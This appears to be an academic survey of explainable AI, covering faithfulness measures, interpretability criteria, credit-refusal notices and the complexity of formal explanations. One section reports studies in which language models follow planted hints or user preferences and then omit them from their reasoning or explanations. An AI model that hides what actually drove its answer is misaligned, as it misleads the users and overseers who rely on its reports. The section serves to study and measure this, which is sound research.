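Páez also denies that causal theories apply, because only numbers pass between the nodes of a network. Buijsman develops this point in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. A program is a specification that many different computers can run. If a faulty chip makes one run produce the wrong answer, the model hasn't changed. Buijsman concludes that the model is an abstract mathematical object and that, strictly speaking, there are no causes inside it.

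Much of Woodward's theory still applies without causal relations, because a model's output depends on its input and the model itself depends on its training data. Buijsman's example is facial recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. The training data consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, and the gap shrank considerably once developers made the data more representative. Pointing to the composition of the training data explains the gap because it shows what would have made the gap smaller.

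But without causes, the flagpole problem comes back. The lending model requires income AND (collateral OR guarantor). Suppose an applicant has all three. If the applicant had lacked income, the model would have refused the loan. Losing the income is also the smallest change that leads to a refusal. So if we judge such statements by the closest alternative, it is also true that if the model had refused, the applicant would have lacked income, though nobody thinks the approval explains the income.

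Buijsman uses the order of the program's steps to supply the missing direction of explanation. Any computer that runs the model has to read the input before it can produce the output, and overwriting the output doesn't change the input. This works, but the order of steps in a running computer is a causal order, as Buijsman accepts. So although he removed causes from the model, he still relies on causes in the machine to determine the direction.

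Some explanations of models don't depend on one step happening before another. For example, a theorem shows that three common statistical definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, except in special cases such as groups with equal base rates. This explains why a system that is perfectly fair by one definition fails another. Buijsman therefore thinks the direction of explanation has different sources in different cases.

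Whether models contain causes seems to make little practical difference. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a neural network by the computations of its internal parts, alter a part and see how the output changes, and they would do this either way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that this research is looking for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense. It also suggests that researchers may be wrong to assume that a network has a single true division into parts, since biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating any of these as the one correct level.

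Räz is a pluralist about explanations of machine learning in general. He suggests classifying them by what they explain and which parts of the system they use to do so. An applicant rejected by a bank wants an explanation of one output and may not care about the model's internals, but the best answer may still have to mention them. Not every question is about why one thing happened instead of another. Answering "What would I have to change?" means taking the model as given, but the applicant may want to know why the bank uses this model at all.

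Räz hopes that pluralists will end up with a limited set of reasonable questions and acceptable answers to each. He admits that nobody has drawn up such a set, and until someone does, pluralism is little help in deciding which explanations to reject.

### Simplified explanations as idealised models

Hardly anyone can use a list of a model's weights, so most methods offer a simpler explanation. Cynthia Rudin, who prefers readable models, objects that these explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model, and nobody would need the original.

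This is a good argument against surrogate models, which are simple models that imitate a complicated one, but it is weaker against explanations in general. The explanation "Anybody with an income and collateral gets the loan" leaves something out and isn't a copy of the lending model, but it is entirely true of that model.

Several philosophers accept that surrogates are false but don't think this disqualifies them. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) replies to Rudin that scientists have never required strict truth. Natural scientists constantly use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions, such as a frictionless surface. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference abstract of the argument in Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), holds that a surrogate can be an idealised representation of the original model. On this view, a good explanation enables the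 people concerned to understand why the system decided as it did. Páez similarly requires only that a surrogate be "true enough".

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, make the same comparison with science but are more worried by it. Newtonian physics is good enough for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can use it safely because they know where it fails, whereas someone given a simplified account of a credit model usually doesn't know where that account fails.

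They give the example of believing that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If you then hear that it has only three wings, you will assume it has lost one. If it has two, it may be a fly. You would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. A linear model can't express this because it gives each feature one fixed weight, so every lost wing counts equally and the effect of the legs can't depend on the wings.

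The lending model has the same difficulty. If the applicant with an income, collateral and a guarantor loses only the collateral or only the guarantor, the model still approves the loan. An explanation based on single changes would therefore include only the income. An applicant who relied on it might give up both the collateral and the guarantor, and the model would then refuse the loan.

Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that an approximation explains reliably only if its recipients know where it holds and where it fails. They complained in 2019 that the field generally avoided testing this. Räz asks people to at least label idealisations as such, but warns that the labels tend to disappear when others reuse the work. Telling a layperson everything that a simplified explanation leaves out could also overload them, which the simplification was meant to prevent. Räz suggests providing an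 expert who can explain the omissions, though this costs much more.

So the comparison with science justifies less than it may seem to. Physicists can ignore friction because they can check how much it affects the problem at hand. A surrogate model's simplifications are just as acceptable once someone has checked their effect in the same way.

### Letting the user specify the explanation

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, runs into the familiar choice between faithful explanations that no one can use and friendly ones that have little to do with the model. Naik and Turán try to avoid both by dividing the work between the user and the designer:

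1. The user says what kind of explanation would count as one. This is the relevance relation R from van Fraassen's theory. A chemist may want to see part of a molecule, and a lawyer may want arguments for and against.
2. The user and the designer refine R together, since the user often starts with only a rough idea. The designer can prepare by working out a menu of explanation types for the field.
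3. The designer takes the trained model N and looks for an explainer E, an algorithm that receives N and an input and returns an explanation of the output in the form that R requires.
4. If the designer can't build one, the task is to show that it is impossible, either because the necessary information is missing or because the computation would take too long.

Their main example uses graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). A molecule can be represented as a graph whose vertices are atoms and whose edges are bonds, and chemists use graph neural networks to classify molecules. An existing method, GNNExplainer, explains a classification by finding a small part of the graph that carries a lot of information about the output. This helps if one cluster of atoms is responsible for the classification.

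Pointing to a small fragment of a graph doesn't help explain properties of the whole graph, such as its radius. The radius is the smallest number r such that some vertex is within r steps of every other vertex. Suppose a network has learned to classify graphs as positive if their radius is at most 2. No small fragment can explain a positive answer, because there could always be a distant vertex outside the fragment.

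A user who cares about the radius can ask for a spanning tree instead, a set of edges that connects all the vertices without forming a loop. Naik and Turán give an example of a graph with 10 vertices, 15 edges and a radius of 2. Their explanation keeps nine of the edges, which lead from vertex 1 to every other vertex in at most two steps. Anyone can check this by tracing the edges. To find the tree, GNNExplainer first weights each edge by its importance to the classification. Naik and Turán then replace the method's usual clean-up step with one designed for a user interested in the radius, and the computation remains efficient.

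The tree proves that the graph has a radius of at most 2, but it may not show why the network classified the graph that way. Every graph of radius 2 contains such a tree, so a procedure that looks for one might find one even if the network had relied on something else, such as the number of edges. Only the edge weights connect the tree to the network. Naik and Turán say it remains to be seen how robust the explanations are when the classification doesn't depend on the radius alone.

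Their other example shows why the second step matters. A Bayesian network represents how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another, and forensic researchers have built an algorithm that turns its calculations into arguments. For one class of networks, the arguments are faithful and quick to compute. But the formal rules for deciding between conflicting arguments don't match experimental findings about human reasoning particularly well, so R still needs work.

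Kitcher and Salmon objected to van Fraassen that if nothing restricts the relevance relation R, anything can explain anything. Naik and Turán leave R to the user and acknowledge that this defers the problem. But they also require the explainer to approximate the model accurately near the input in question. If a loan applicant insisted that only star signs count as reasons, and the lending model had no input for star signs, the designer would have to report that no such explainer exists. R determines the form of an explanation, but whether an explanation of that form is correct depends on the model. Räz similarly points out that which nearby inputs would reverse a decision depends on facts about the model, regardless of who asks.

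This answers the most serious part of the objection, but not all of it. Naik and Turán don't define "accurate", so whether bad explanations are excluded depends on the measure of faithfulness the designer chooses. Somebody also has to decide who counts as the user. If a bank specified R, it could ask for reasons that are all accurate but never mention the one feature it would prefer not to discuss. Naik and Turán recommend their method for science, medicine and forensics, where experts already share ideas about what counts as a reason and the model assists people instead of deciding for them. It seems much less suitable for lending.

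### Scoring explanations of a network's internals

Researchers who study model internals have a different problem, which is choosing between explanations. Two teams analysed the same model on the same task and gave seemingly valid explanations that described incompatible mechanisms. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites this case and draws on the philosophy of science for criteria that could settle it.

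They first define a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability as one that is about the model itself, refers to real entities inside it, makes testable predictions and traces a continuous causal chain. Buijsman would object to the last condition. They then collect "explanatory virtues", properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. These come from Bayesian probability theory, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch and Hempel's work on laws.

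Most of the virtues have a formula. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, accuracy is P(x₁, …, xₙ | E), the probability that E gives to all the observations together. Co-explanation measures how much E gains by connecting them:

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose someone explains the lending model by saying that a guarantor makes no difference to people with collateral. Two applicants both have collateral and differ only in whether they have a guarantor. The explanation implies that they get the same decision but not which one, so each has a ½ probability of approval, and the probability that both are approved is also ½. If the two decisions were independent, the probability that both are approved would be ½ × ½ = ¼. The ratio of ½ to ¼ is 2, so the explanation scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit for co-explanation.

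| Virtue | Definition | Can researchers measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probability that E gives to the data it was made to fit | Yes, if E assigns probabilities |
| Fruitfulness | Probability that E gives to data unavailable when it was made | Yes, on new data, with the same proviso |
| Co-explanation | Gain from predicting observations together | Yes, with the same proviso |
| Simplicity | Number of entities, length in bits, or length of the shortest program that generates E | Length in bits, given an agreed way of writing E down |
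| Being hard to vary | No small edit to E improves log accuracy minus complexity | Only after choosing a measure of complexity |
| Lawfulness | E appeals to general laws or principles | No formula, so it takes judgement |

The proviso about probabilities is serious because a diagram of a network's parts doesn't assign any until somebody turns it into a predictive model. Simplicity is also hard to measure, since people can disagree about what counts as one entity, and no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity among the three most important virtues, along with fruitfulness and being hard to vary, but they call the right measure of it an open question.

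The way simplicity is measured can change which features researchers find in a model. Sparse autoencoders describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. With a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several, and researchers have had no principled way to choose between the versions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring simplicity by description length, instead of by the number of active features, avoids unwanted splitting. Williams and colleagues doubt that splitting is always a problem, since it may show that different divisions suit different purposes.

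Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare whole methods using a rubric, rather than by calculating scores from the formulas. The rubric records how far a method rewards each virtue, with up to three grades per virtue. Circuit analysis, which looks for the internal components responsible for a behaviour, does well on testable predictions but poorly on unification and general laws, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time. Compact proofs, which convert an explanation into a guarantee about the model's performance, take account of many of the virtues.

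They also assess the complete record of a network's computation on an input, which is close to the deduction that Erasmus and his co-authors offered for the mammogram network. They find the record valid, accurate, consistent and testable, but also extremely complex. It predicts nothing new, contains no general laws and treats every input separately. They conclude that it is a valid explanation but not a good one, which supports both the claim by Erasmus and his co-authors that networks are explainable and Páez's complaint that the explanation doesn't help.

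The framework is less decisive when two explanations each have some of the virtues. More accurate explanations are often more complex, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi let researchers weigh the virtues according to their goals. Two teams with different goals could therefore apply the same criteria to the same pair of explanations and prefer different ones.

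## When is an explanation faithful to the model?

Naik and Turán leave open how to measure an explanation's accuracy. This is hard partly because an explanation can be right about a model's output but wrong about how the model produces it.

### Same outputs, different steps

Two programs can make the same lending decisions by different methods. The two-check program first checks whether the applicant has collateral or a guarantor, then whether the applicant has an income, and approves the loan only if both checks pass. The points program gives two points for an income and one each for collateral and a guarantor, and approves the loan if the total is at least three.

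Suppose both programs refuse an applicant who has collateral and a guarantor but no income, and someone explains, "The applicant passed the check for collateral or a guarantor and then failed the check for income." This is true of the two-check program, but the points program has no such checks. Its running total went from 0 to 1 to 2, and 2 was too low. We could find this mistake only by looking inside the program.

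*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's, over some set of inputs.

However, layers may be the wrong unit. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) that engineers can sometimes flatten a computation of several layers into fewer, so the number of layers is partly a choice of implementation. They ask instead that an explanation be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does, with an error of at most ε. The person who wants the explanation chooses ε, the error measure and the inputs that matter. By this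 definition, an explanation is faithful to a certain degree and for certain inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many tests of faithfulness rest on an unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Half of this is false, because the two lending programs make the same decisions through different steps. The other half is true, since the same steps always give the same outputs, so an explanation that implies the wrong output can't describe the steps correctly. But critics have also used the assumption to reject any method that gives different explanations for two models with identical decisions, which would rule out a method that correctly told the two lending programs apart.

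Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging faithfulness by how people react, because an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task by trusting the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

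Like Rudin, they expect any simplified explanation to go wrong somewhere, but their response is to ask for measures of degree.

### Three measures that disagree

Most measures in use depend only on the model's outputs. They start from a score s(x), such as the probability the model assigns to its predicted class for input x. An explanation can be a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number, or a *rationale*, which is just a set of features R. Researchers usually turn an attribution into a rationale by taking the features with the highest numbers.

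- **Infidelity** = the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])². Here φ is the list of attributions, I is a random change to the input, and φ·I is the fall in the score that the attributions predict. The measure is the squared error of that prediction, so lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). This is the score lost when the rationale is all the model has to go on, so lower is better.
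- **Comprehensiveness** = s(x) − s(x with R deleted). This is the score lost without the rationale, so higher is better.

In the lending model, approval scores 1, refusal scores 0, and "deleting" a feature means changing it to no. For the applicant with all three features, the rationale "income" has the best possible comprehensiveness, 1, because the model refuses anyone without an income. It also has the worst possible sufficiency, 1, because the model refuses anyone who has only an income. Comprehensiveness resembles a contrastive reason and sufficiency resembles a sufficient reason, but the exact definitions of those reasons consider every value the features could take, while these measures use only one.

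In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega construct a case in which all three measures conflict. A model has four on-off features. With all four on, the score is 20. Switching off feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, feature 2 by 3, feature 3 by 2 and feature 4 by 1. With only two features on, the scores are much lower:

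| Features left on | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

The comparison covers three explanations. For infidelity, the random change switches off one feature, and each feature is equally likely to be chosen. For the other two measures, the rationale consists of the two features with the highest numbers.

| Explanation | Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
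|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation A predicts the effect of every single-feature change perfectly, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only features 1 and 2 lowers the model's output by 19 of its 20 points. Explanation C scores best on comprehensiveness because deleting features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, which do little by themselves. Explanation B is wrong about feature 1 by 10 points, but keeping only its two chosen features preserves the most output.

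Switching a feature on never lowers the model's score, so nothing about its behavior here is strange. Its features interact, as they do in most models worth explaining.

Some measures are also easy to satisfy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that checks whether the attributions add up to the difference in score between the input and a reference input, and notes that methods designed to add up pass it trivially. If the applicant with all three features were compared with an applicant with none, an attribution that assigned the whole difference to the guarantor would pass.

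### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues give three possible sources for this kind of disagreement. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They might share one idea that leaves some details open, and each measure might fill in those details differently. Or they might be measuring the same quantity with imperfect instruments.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that it is mostly a matter of things left open. They rewrite eight measures in a single form:

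Faith(e) = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν.

The distribution ν determines which comparisons ω to make between the explained input and other inputs. The rule ℓ assesses the model's response to each comparison, and 𝒜 aggregates the assessments into one number. The rewritten measures rank explanations exactly as the originals do, so any difference between them lies in these three choices. Four of the eight show the range:

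| Measure | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Fall in score, paired with the set's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | Fall in score, the larger the better | None needed |
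| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Fall in score, the smaller the better | None needed |

They also argue, without relying on the formula, that only a definite claim can be faithful, because being faithful means being accurate. The rationale "income" isn't a definite claim. It could mean that the applicant would have failed without an income, or that having an income was enough to succeed. For the lending model, the first is true and the second is false, so the rationale is neither faithful nor unfaithful until someone specifies which it means.

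This seems right about rationales and attributions, but it is less convincing as evidence that researchers share one idea of faithfulness. The formula covers only measures that use the model's scores, so it leaves out anyone who thinks faithfulness is about internal steps. Shanklin and colleagues mention this other view and limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure they studied.

Others have drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from the same disagreement. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover wrote in 2025 that the measures they tested "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". In the same year, Azzolin and colleagues questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for graph neural networks.

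Disagreement between measures doesn't by itself show that any of them is faulty. In the four-feature example, each measure computes its own quantity exactly, and they still conflict. But some measures do have faults, whichever meaning of "faithful" we choose. Deleting half the words of a sentence can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training, and the score may fall because the text is strange. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a worse failure, in a measure of how far a language model's answer shifts when researchers remove its written reasoning. When they compared two models, the measure ranked the one that was less faithful by an outside criterion above the other. A developer has to decide what people should learn from the explanation, and also check that the measure works.

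### What the law settles about credit refusals

For example, US law requires a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an *adverse action notice* stating the "principal reasons". Congress expected lenders who had to explain themselves to be less likely to discriminate, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short. Under the consumer finance regulator's official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and lenders may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. In 2025 the regulator withdrew its guidance on how this requirement applies to complex algorithms, but the requirement still stands.

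Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. The procedure compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile and uses a version of the Shapley value to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history. The Shapley value averages a factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors could change. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to ranking notices by a variant of faithfulness correlation, and ask which parts of the procedure have a basis in law.

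A lender can't cite credit history if its model has no such input. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so its notice contains no numbers that could be tested with a measure like infidelity.

The choice of reference profile is partly settled. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so it makes sense to compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified. This comparison also tells applicants more about what they were missing, and Shanklin and colleagues think the setting justifies it. One of the regulator's two example methods uses it, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so the support comes as much from the purpose of the notice as from the rules. The bank's procedure allows a profile that only just qualified, but its published illustration uses a much stronger one, at the favourable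 75th percentile on every input.

The law doesn't settle how to treat factors that work together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving each of the combined factors 2. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the combined factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

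Ranking factors by what happens when each changes alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues offer no replacement rule, and they leave the assessment and aggregation for later work. So even in this case, which has a statute, an official commentary and a stated purpose, their method narrows one choice and leaves several others open.

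### Explanations that models write themselves

Language models can explain their answers in plain words. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and any of them will produce an explanation afterwards if asked. These explanations take little computation to produce and are easy to read, but they may leave out what determined the answer.

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question, asking it again with a cue pointing to a wrong option, and keeping the cases where the model switches to that option. The cue almost certainly caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested seven kinds of cue. DeepSeek R1, which its developers had trained to reason at length, mentioned the cue in between 0% and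 59% of switched answers, depending on the kind of cue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not have that training, did so in at most 7% for any kind.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a much larger version of this experiment, with 12 open-weight reasoning models. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had given that answer before, and an answer key obtained without authorisation. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The answer key was acknowledged in 79.4% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the claim about an earlier answer.

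Users often see only the final answer, but Young found telltale keywords in only 28.6% of final answers, compared with about 87.5% of reasoning traces. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were zero and 93%.

Faithfulness rates from studies with different scoring methods are not comparable. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of language models to judge the cases that the search missed raised it to 82.6%. A single model, Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint, gave the 69.7% above. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the combined method and seventh by the single judge. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the combined method gave 97.3% and the single judge gave 53.9%. A trace can mention the professor and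 then present the answer as the result of independent working. Such a trace is faithful if the standard is mentioning the hint, but not if the standard is admitting to relying on it.

A hint in an exam question is also an artificial case. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested situations closer to how people use AI agents. Before each question, a cue revealed what the user would like to hear. For example, a cue that the user was liberal or conservative came before a question about resettling refugees. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool, with identical wording in both places. Among the answers that followed the user's preference, the researchers counted how many came with reasoning that stated the decision to follow it.

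All 15 models stated it less often when the cue came through a tool than in the user's message, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. This matters because agents get much of their information through tools. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Misunderstanding the cues is unlikely to be the cause, since each of the 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them state it more often.

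Explanations given after the answer seem to be the least faithful. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told small models that "a domain expert" had chosen a wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

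Eftekharizadeh leaves open why the explanations omit the expert's opinion. The model may construct a story from the answer alone, or the opinion may influence the explanation without appearing in it. In both cases, the explanation leaves out the main cause of the answer. Experiments on the models' internals didn't settle which of these happens. In the most promising case, editing the internal direction that seemed to encode the cue had a clear effect, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect.

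Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think tests like these give too dark a picture. Planted cues work only while models fall for them, and stronger models do so less and less. Mayne and colleagues instead ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on a similar input. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts the first one's verdict on a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

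gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model's own explanations also did better than other models' explanations of the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

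But that advantage is small. The Claude 4.5 models' own explanations gave a gain of 30.2%, and other models' explanations gave 28.0%. The largest difference for any model family was 4.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from what any capable model could write after seeing the question and the answer. And because the test concerns outputs, it can't show that an explanation describes the right steps. For example, the story about two checks would help somebody predict the points program's outputs perfectly.

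The results are consistent with the planted-cue studies. An explanation can correctly describe how a model weighs age and chest pain and still omit the expert's hint that decided a particular case. Mayne and colleagues also found that 5–15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues accept that a good average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

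## How hard is it to compute an explanation that meets an exact definition?

Sufficient and contrastive reasons each come with a guarantee, so they suit settings where a good average isn't enough. Establishing that guarantee can take a lot of computation, depending on the type of model and how short the explanation has to be.

### Two exact definitions

Let f be a model, x the input to explain, and z any other input. For a set S of features, write S̄ for the features outside it. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define the two kinds of reason by mixing x and z:

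- S is a *sufficient reason* for f(x) if f(x_S; z_S̄) = f(x) for every z. The features in S keep their values from x, the others take any values at all, and the output stays the same.
- S is a *contrastive reason* for f(x) if f(z_S; x_S̄) ≠ f(x) for some z. Only the features in S change, and some change to them gives a different output.

The lending model approves an applicant who has an income AND (collateral OR a guarantor). For the applicant with all three, there are only eight sets of features to try.

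| Set S | Does keeping S guarantee approval? | Can changing only S lead to refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| No features | No | No |
| Income | No | Yes |
| Collateral | No | No |
| Guarantor | No | No |
| Income, collateral | Yes | Yes |
| Income, guarantor | Yes | Yes |
| Collateral, guarantor | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes |

The two columns are linked because a set is a contrastive reason exactly when the features outside it don't guarantee the output. For example, changing only the collateral can't lead to a refusal, because the income and the guarantor are enough to guarantee approval.

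A sufficient or contrastive reason remains valid when features are added to it. The complete application form is therefore always a sufficient reason, but an uninformative one, so researchers look for minimal sets. The minimal sufficient reasons here are {income, collateral} and {income, guarantor}. The minimal contrastive reasons are {income} and {collateral, guarantor}.

"Minimal" has two meanings. Losing both collateral and guarantor leads to a refusal, but losing only one of them does not, so neither feature is superfluous and the set {collateral, guarantor} is subset-minimal. It isn't cardinally minimal, because losing income alone also leads to a refusal, and {income} is a smaller set. A cardinally minimal set is always subset-minimal too.

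The smallest reason is not always the most useful, since a tool that reports only {income} would not warn the applicant against giving up both the collateral and the guarantor.

### Trees, points systems and networks

A decision tree is a flowchart that checks one feature at a time. A tree for the lending model could first check for income and refuse anyone without any. It would then check for collateral and approve anyone who has it. Finally, it would check whether the remaining applicants have a guarantor, approve those who do and refuse the rest.

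This tree has two paths to refusal. The approved applicant differs from one path only in income, and from the other in both collateral and guarantor. These two sets of features are the minimal contrastive reasons. A sufficient reason has to rule out both paths, so it needs at least one feature from each set, which means income plus either collateral or guarantor.

A program can quickly write out such lists for any tree, because a tree has no more routes than branches. It can then use them to find the smallest change that reverses the output, or to check whether a proposed set of features blocks every route. Finding the *fewest* features that block every route is much harder when many lists overlap. Barceló and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so finding the shortest guarantee can be intractable even for decision trees, the usual example of a readable model.

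They compared trees with neural networks and perceptrons, which are points systems like the one that gives two points for an income. The class #P in their results contains counting problems, where the task is to find how many solutions there are instead of whether one exists. Theorists widely believe that the hardest problems in #P are harder than anything in Σ₂ᵖ.

| Question | Decision trees | Points systems | Neural networks |
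|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many of the inputs with these feature values does the model approve? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The neurons in a neural network can compute AND, OR and NOT, so a network can encode any logical formula. Checking whether a set of features guarantees a decision such as approval can therefore be as hard as checking whether a formula is true for all values of its variables, which is a standard co-NP-complete problem. One counterexample is enough to refute a proposed set, but if none exists, no known method is guaranteed to give a short proof of that.

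Looking for the smallest sufficient reason adds a search on top of that check. The question has this form:

*There is* a set S of at most k features such that, *for all* inputs z, f(x_S; z_S̄) = f(x).

Someone who guesses the right S must still check that the condition holds for all z. In a tree this check is quick, so only the search for S is hard and the problem is in NP. In a network both the search and the check are hard, so the problem rises to Σ₂ᵖ. The question about reversing an output contains a "there is" but no "for all", so it stays in NP.

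Barceló and colleagues propose calling one type of model more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. By this measure, trees are more interpretable than networks on all four questions, and points systems are more interpretable than networks on the first three. Neither trees nor points systems are more interpretable overall, because finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for points systems, while counting is easier for trees. A fast algorithm can at least approximate the count for a points system as closely as we like, but under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can do this for networks.

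They don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability. Oddly, it counts even a tree with a billion branches as interpretable, because it measures how the work grows with the size of the model.

The hardness results for networks hold even when there are only a few layers, so they don't show whether deep networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. Barceló and colleagues used a finer theory of complexity to show that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This result applies to networks whose weights have few digits, and it depends on an unproved assumption about the classes in that theory.

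### Dropping one feature at a time

It is much easier to find a subset-minimal sufficient reason than a smallest one. The usual method is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders a choice:

1. Start with the set of all n features.
2. Pick a feature and check whether the rest of the set would still guarantee the output without it.
3. If so, drop the feature. If not, keep it.
4. Continue until every feature has had one turn.

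For the approved applicant, suppose we try removing income first. Collateral and a guarantor aren't enough to ensure approval, so we keep income. Income and a guarantor are enough, so we drop the collateral. Income alone is not enough, so we keep the guarantor. After three checks, the result is {income, guarantor}. If we had tried removing the guarantor before the collateral, the result would have been {income, collateral}.

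Each feature needs to be checked only once, because removing features from a set that isn't a sufficient reason can never make it one. If income couldn't be removed while the set still contained other features, it can't be removed after some of them have gone. The method therefore makes exactly n checks, so with 60 features it makes 60 checks instead of one for each of the 2⁶⁰ possible sets. Every check is quick for a tree, so the method runs in polynomial time, but each check may be hard for a network.

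The method can return an explanation far larger than the smallest one. Bassan, Huang and Katz use a formula that we can read as a more generous lender, who approves anyone with an income OR (collateral AND a guarantor). For an applicant with all three, income alone guarantees approval. But if the method tries removing income first, it finds that collateral and a guarantor are enough, so it drops income and returns two features instead of one. If the alternative to an income were meeting 59 other requirements, the method could return all 59.

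### Guarantees that usually hold

Strict sufficient reasons have to hold for every possible input, including very unlikely ones, and this can make them too long to be informative. Many researchers therefore accept a guarantee that holds with probability at least δ. A set S is a δ-sufficient reason if

Pr[f(z) = f(x), given that z matches x on S] ≥ δ,

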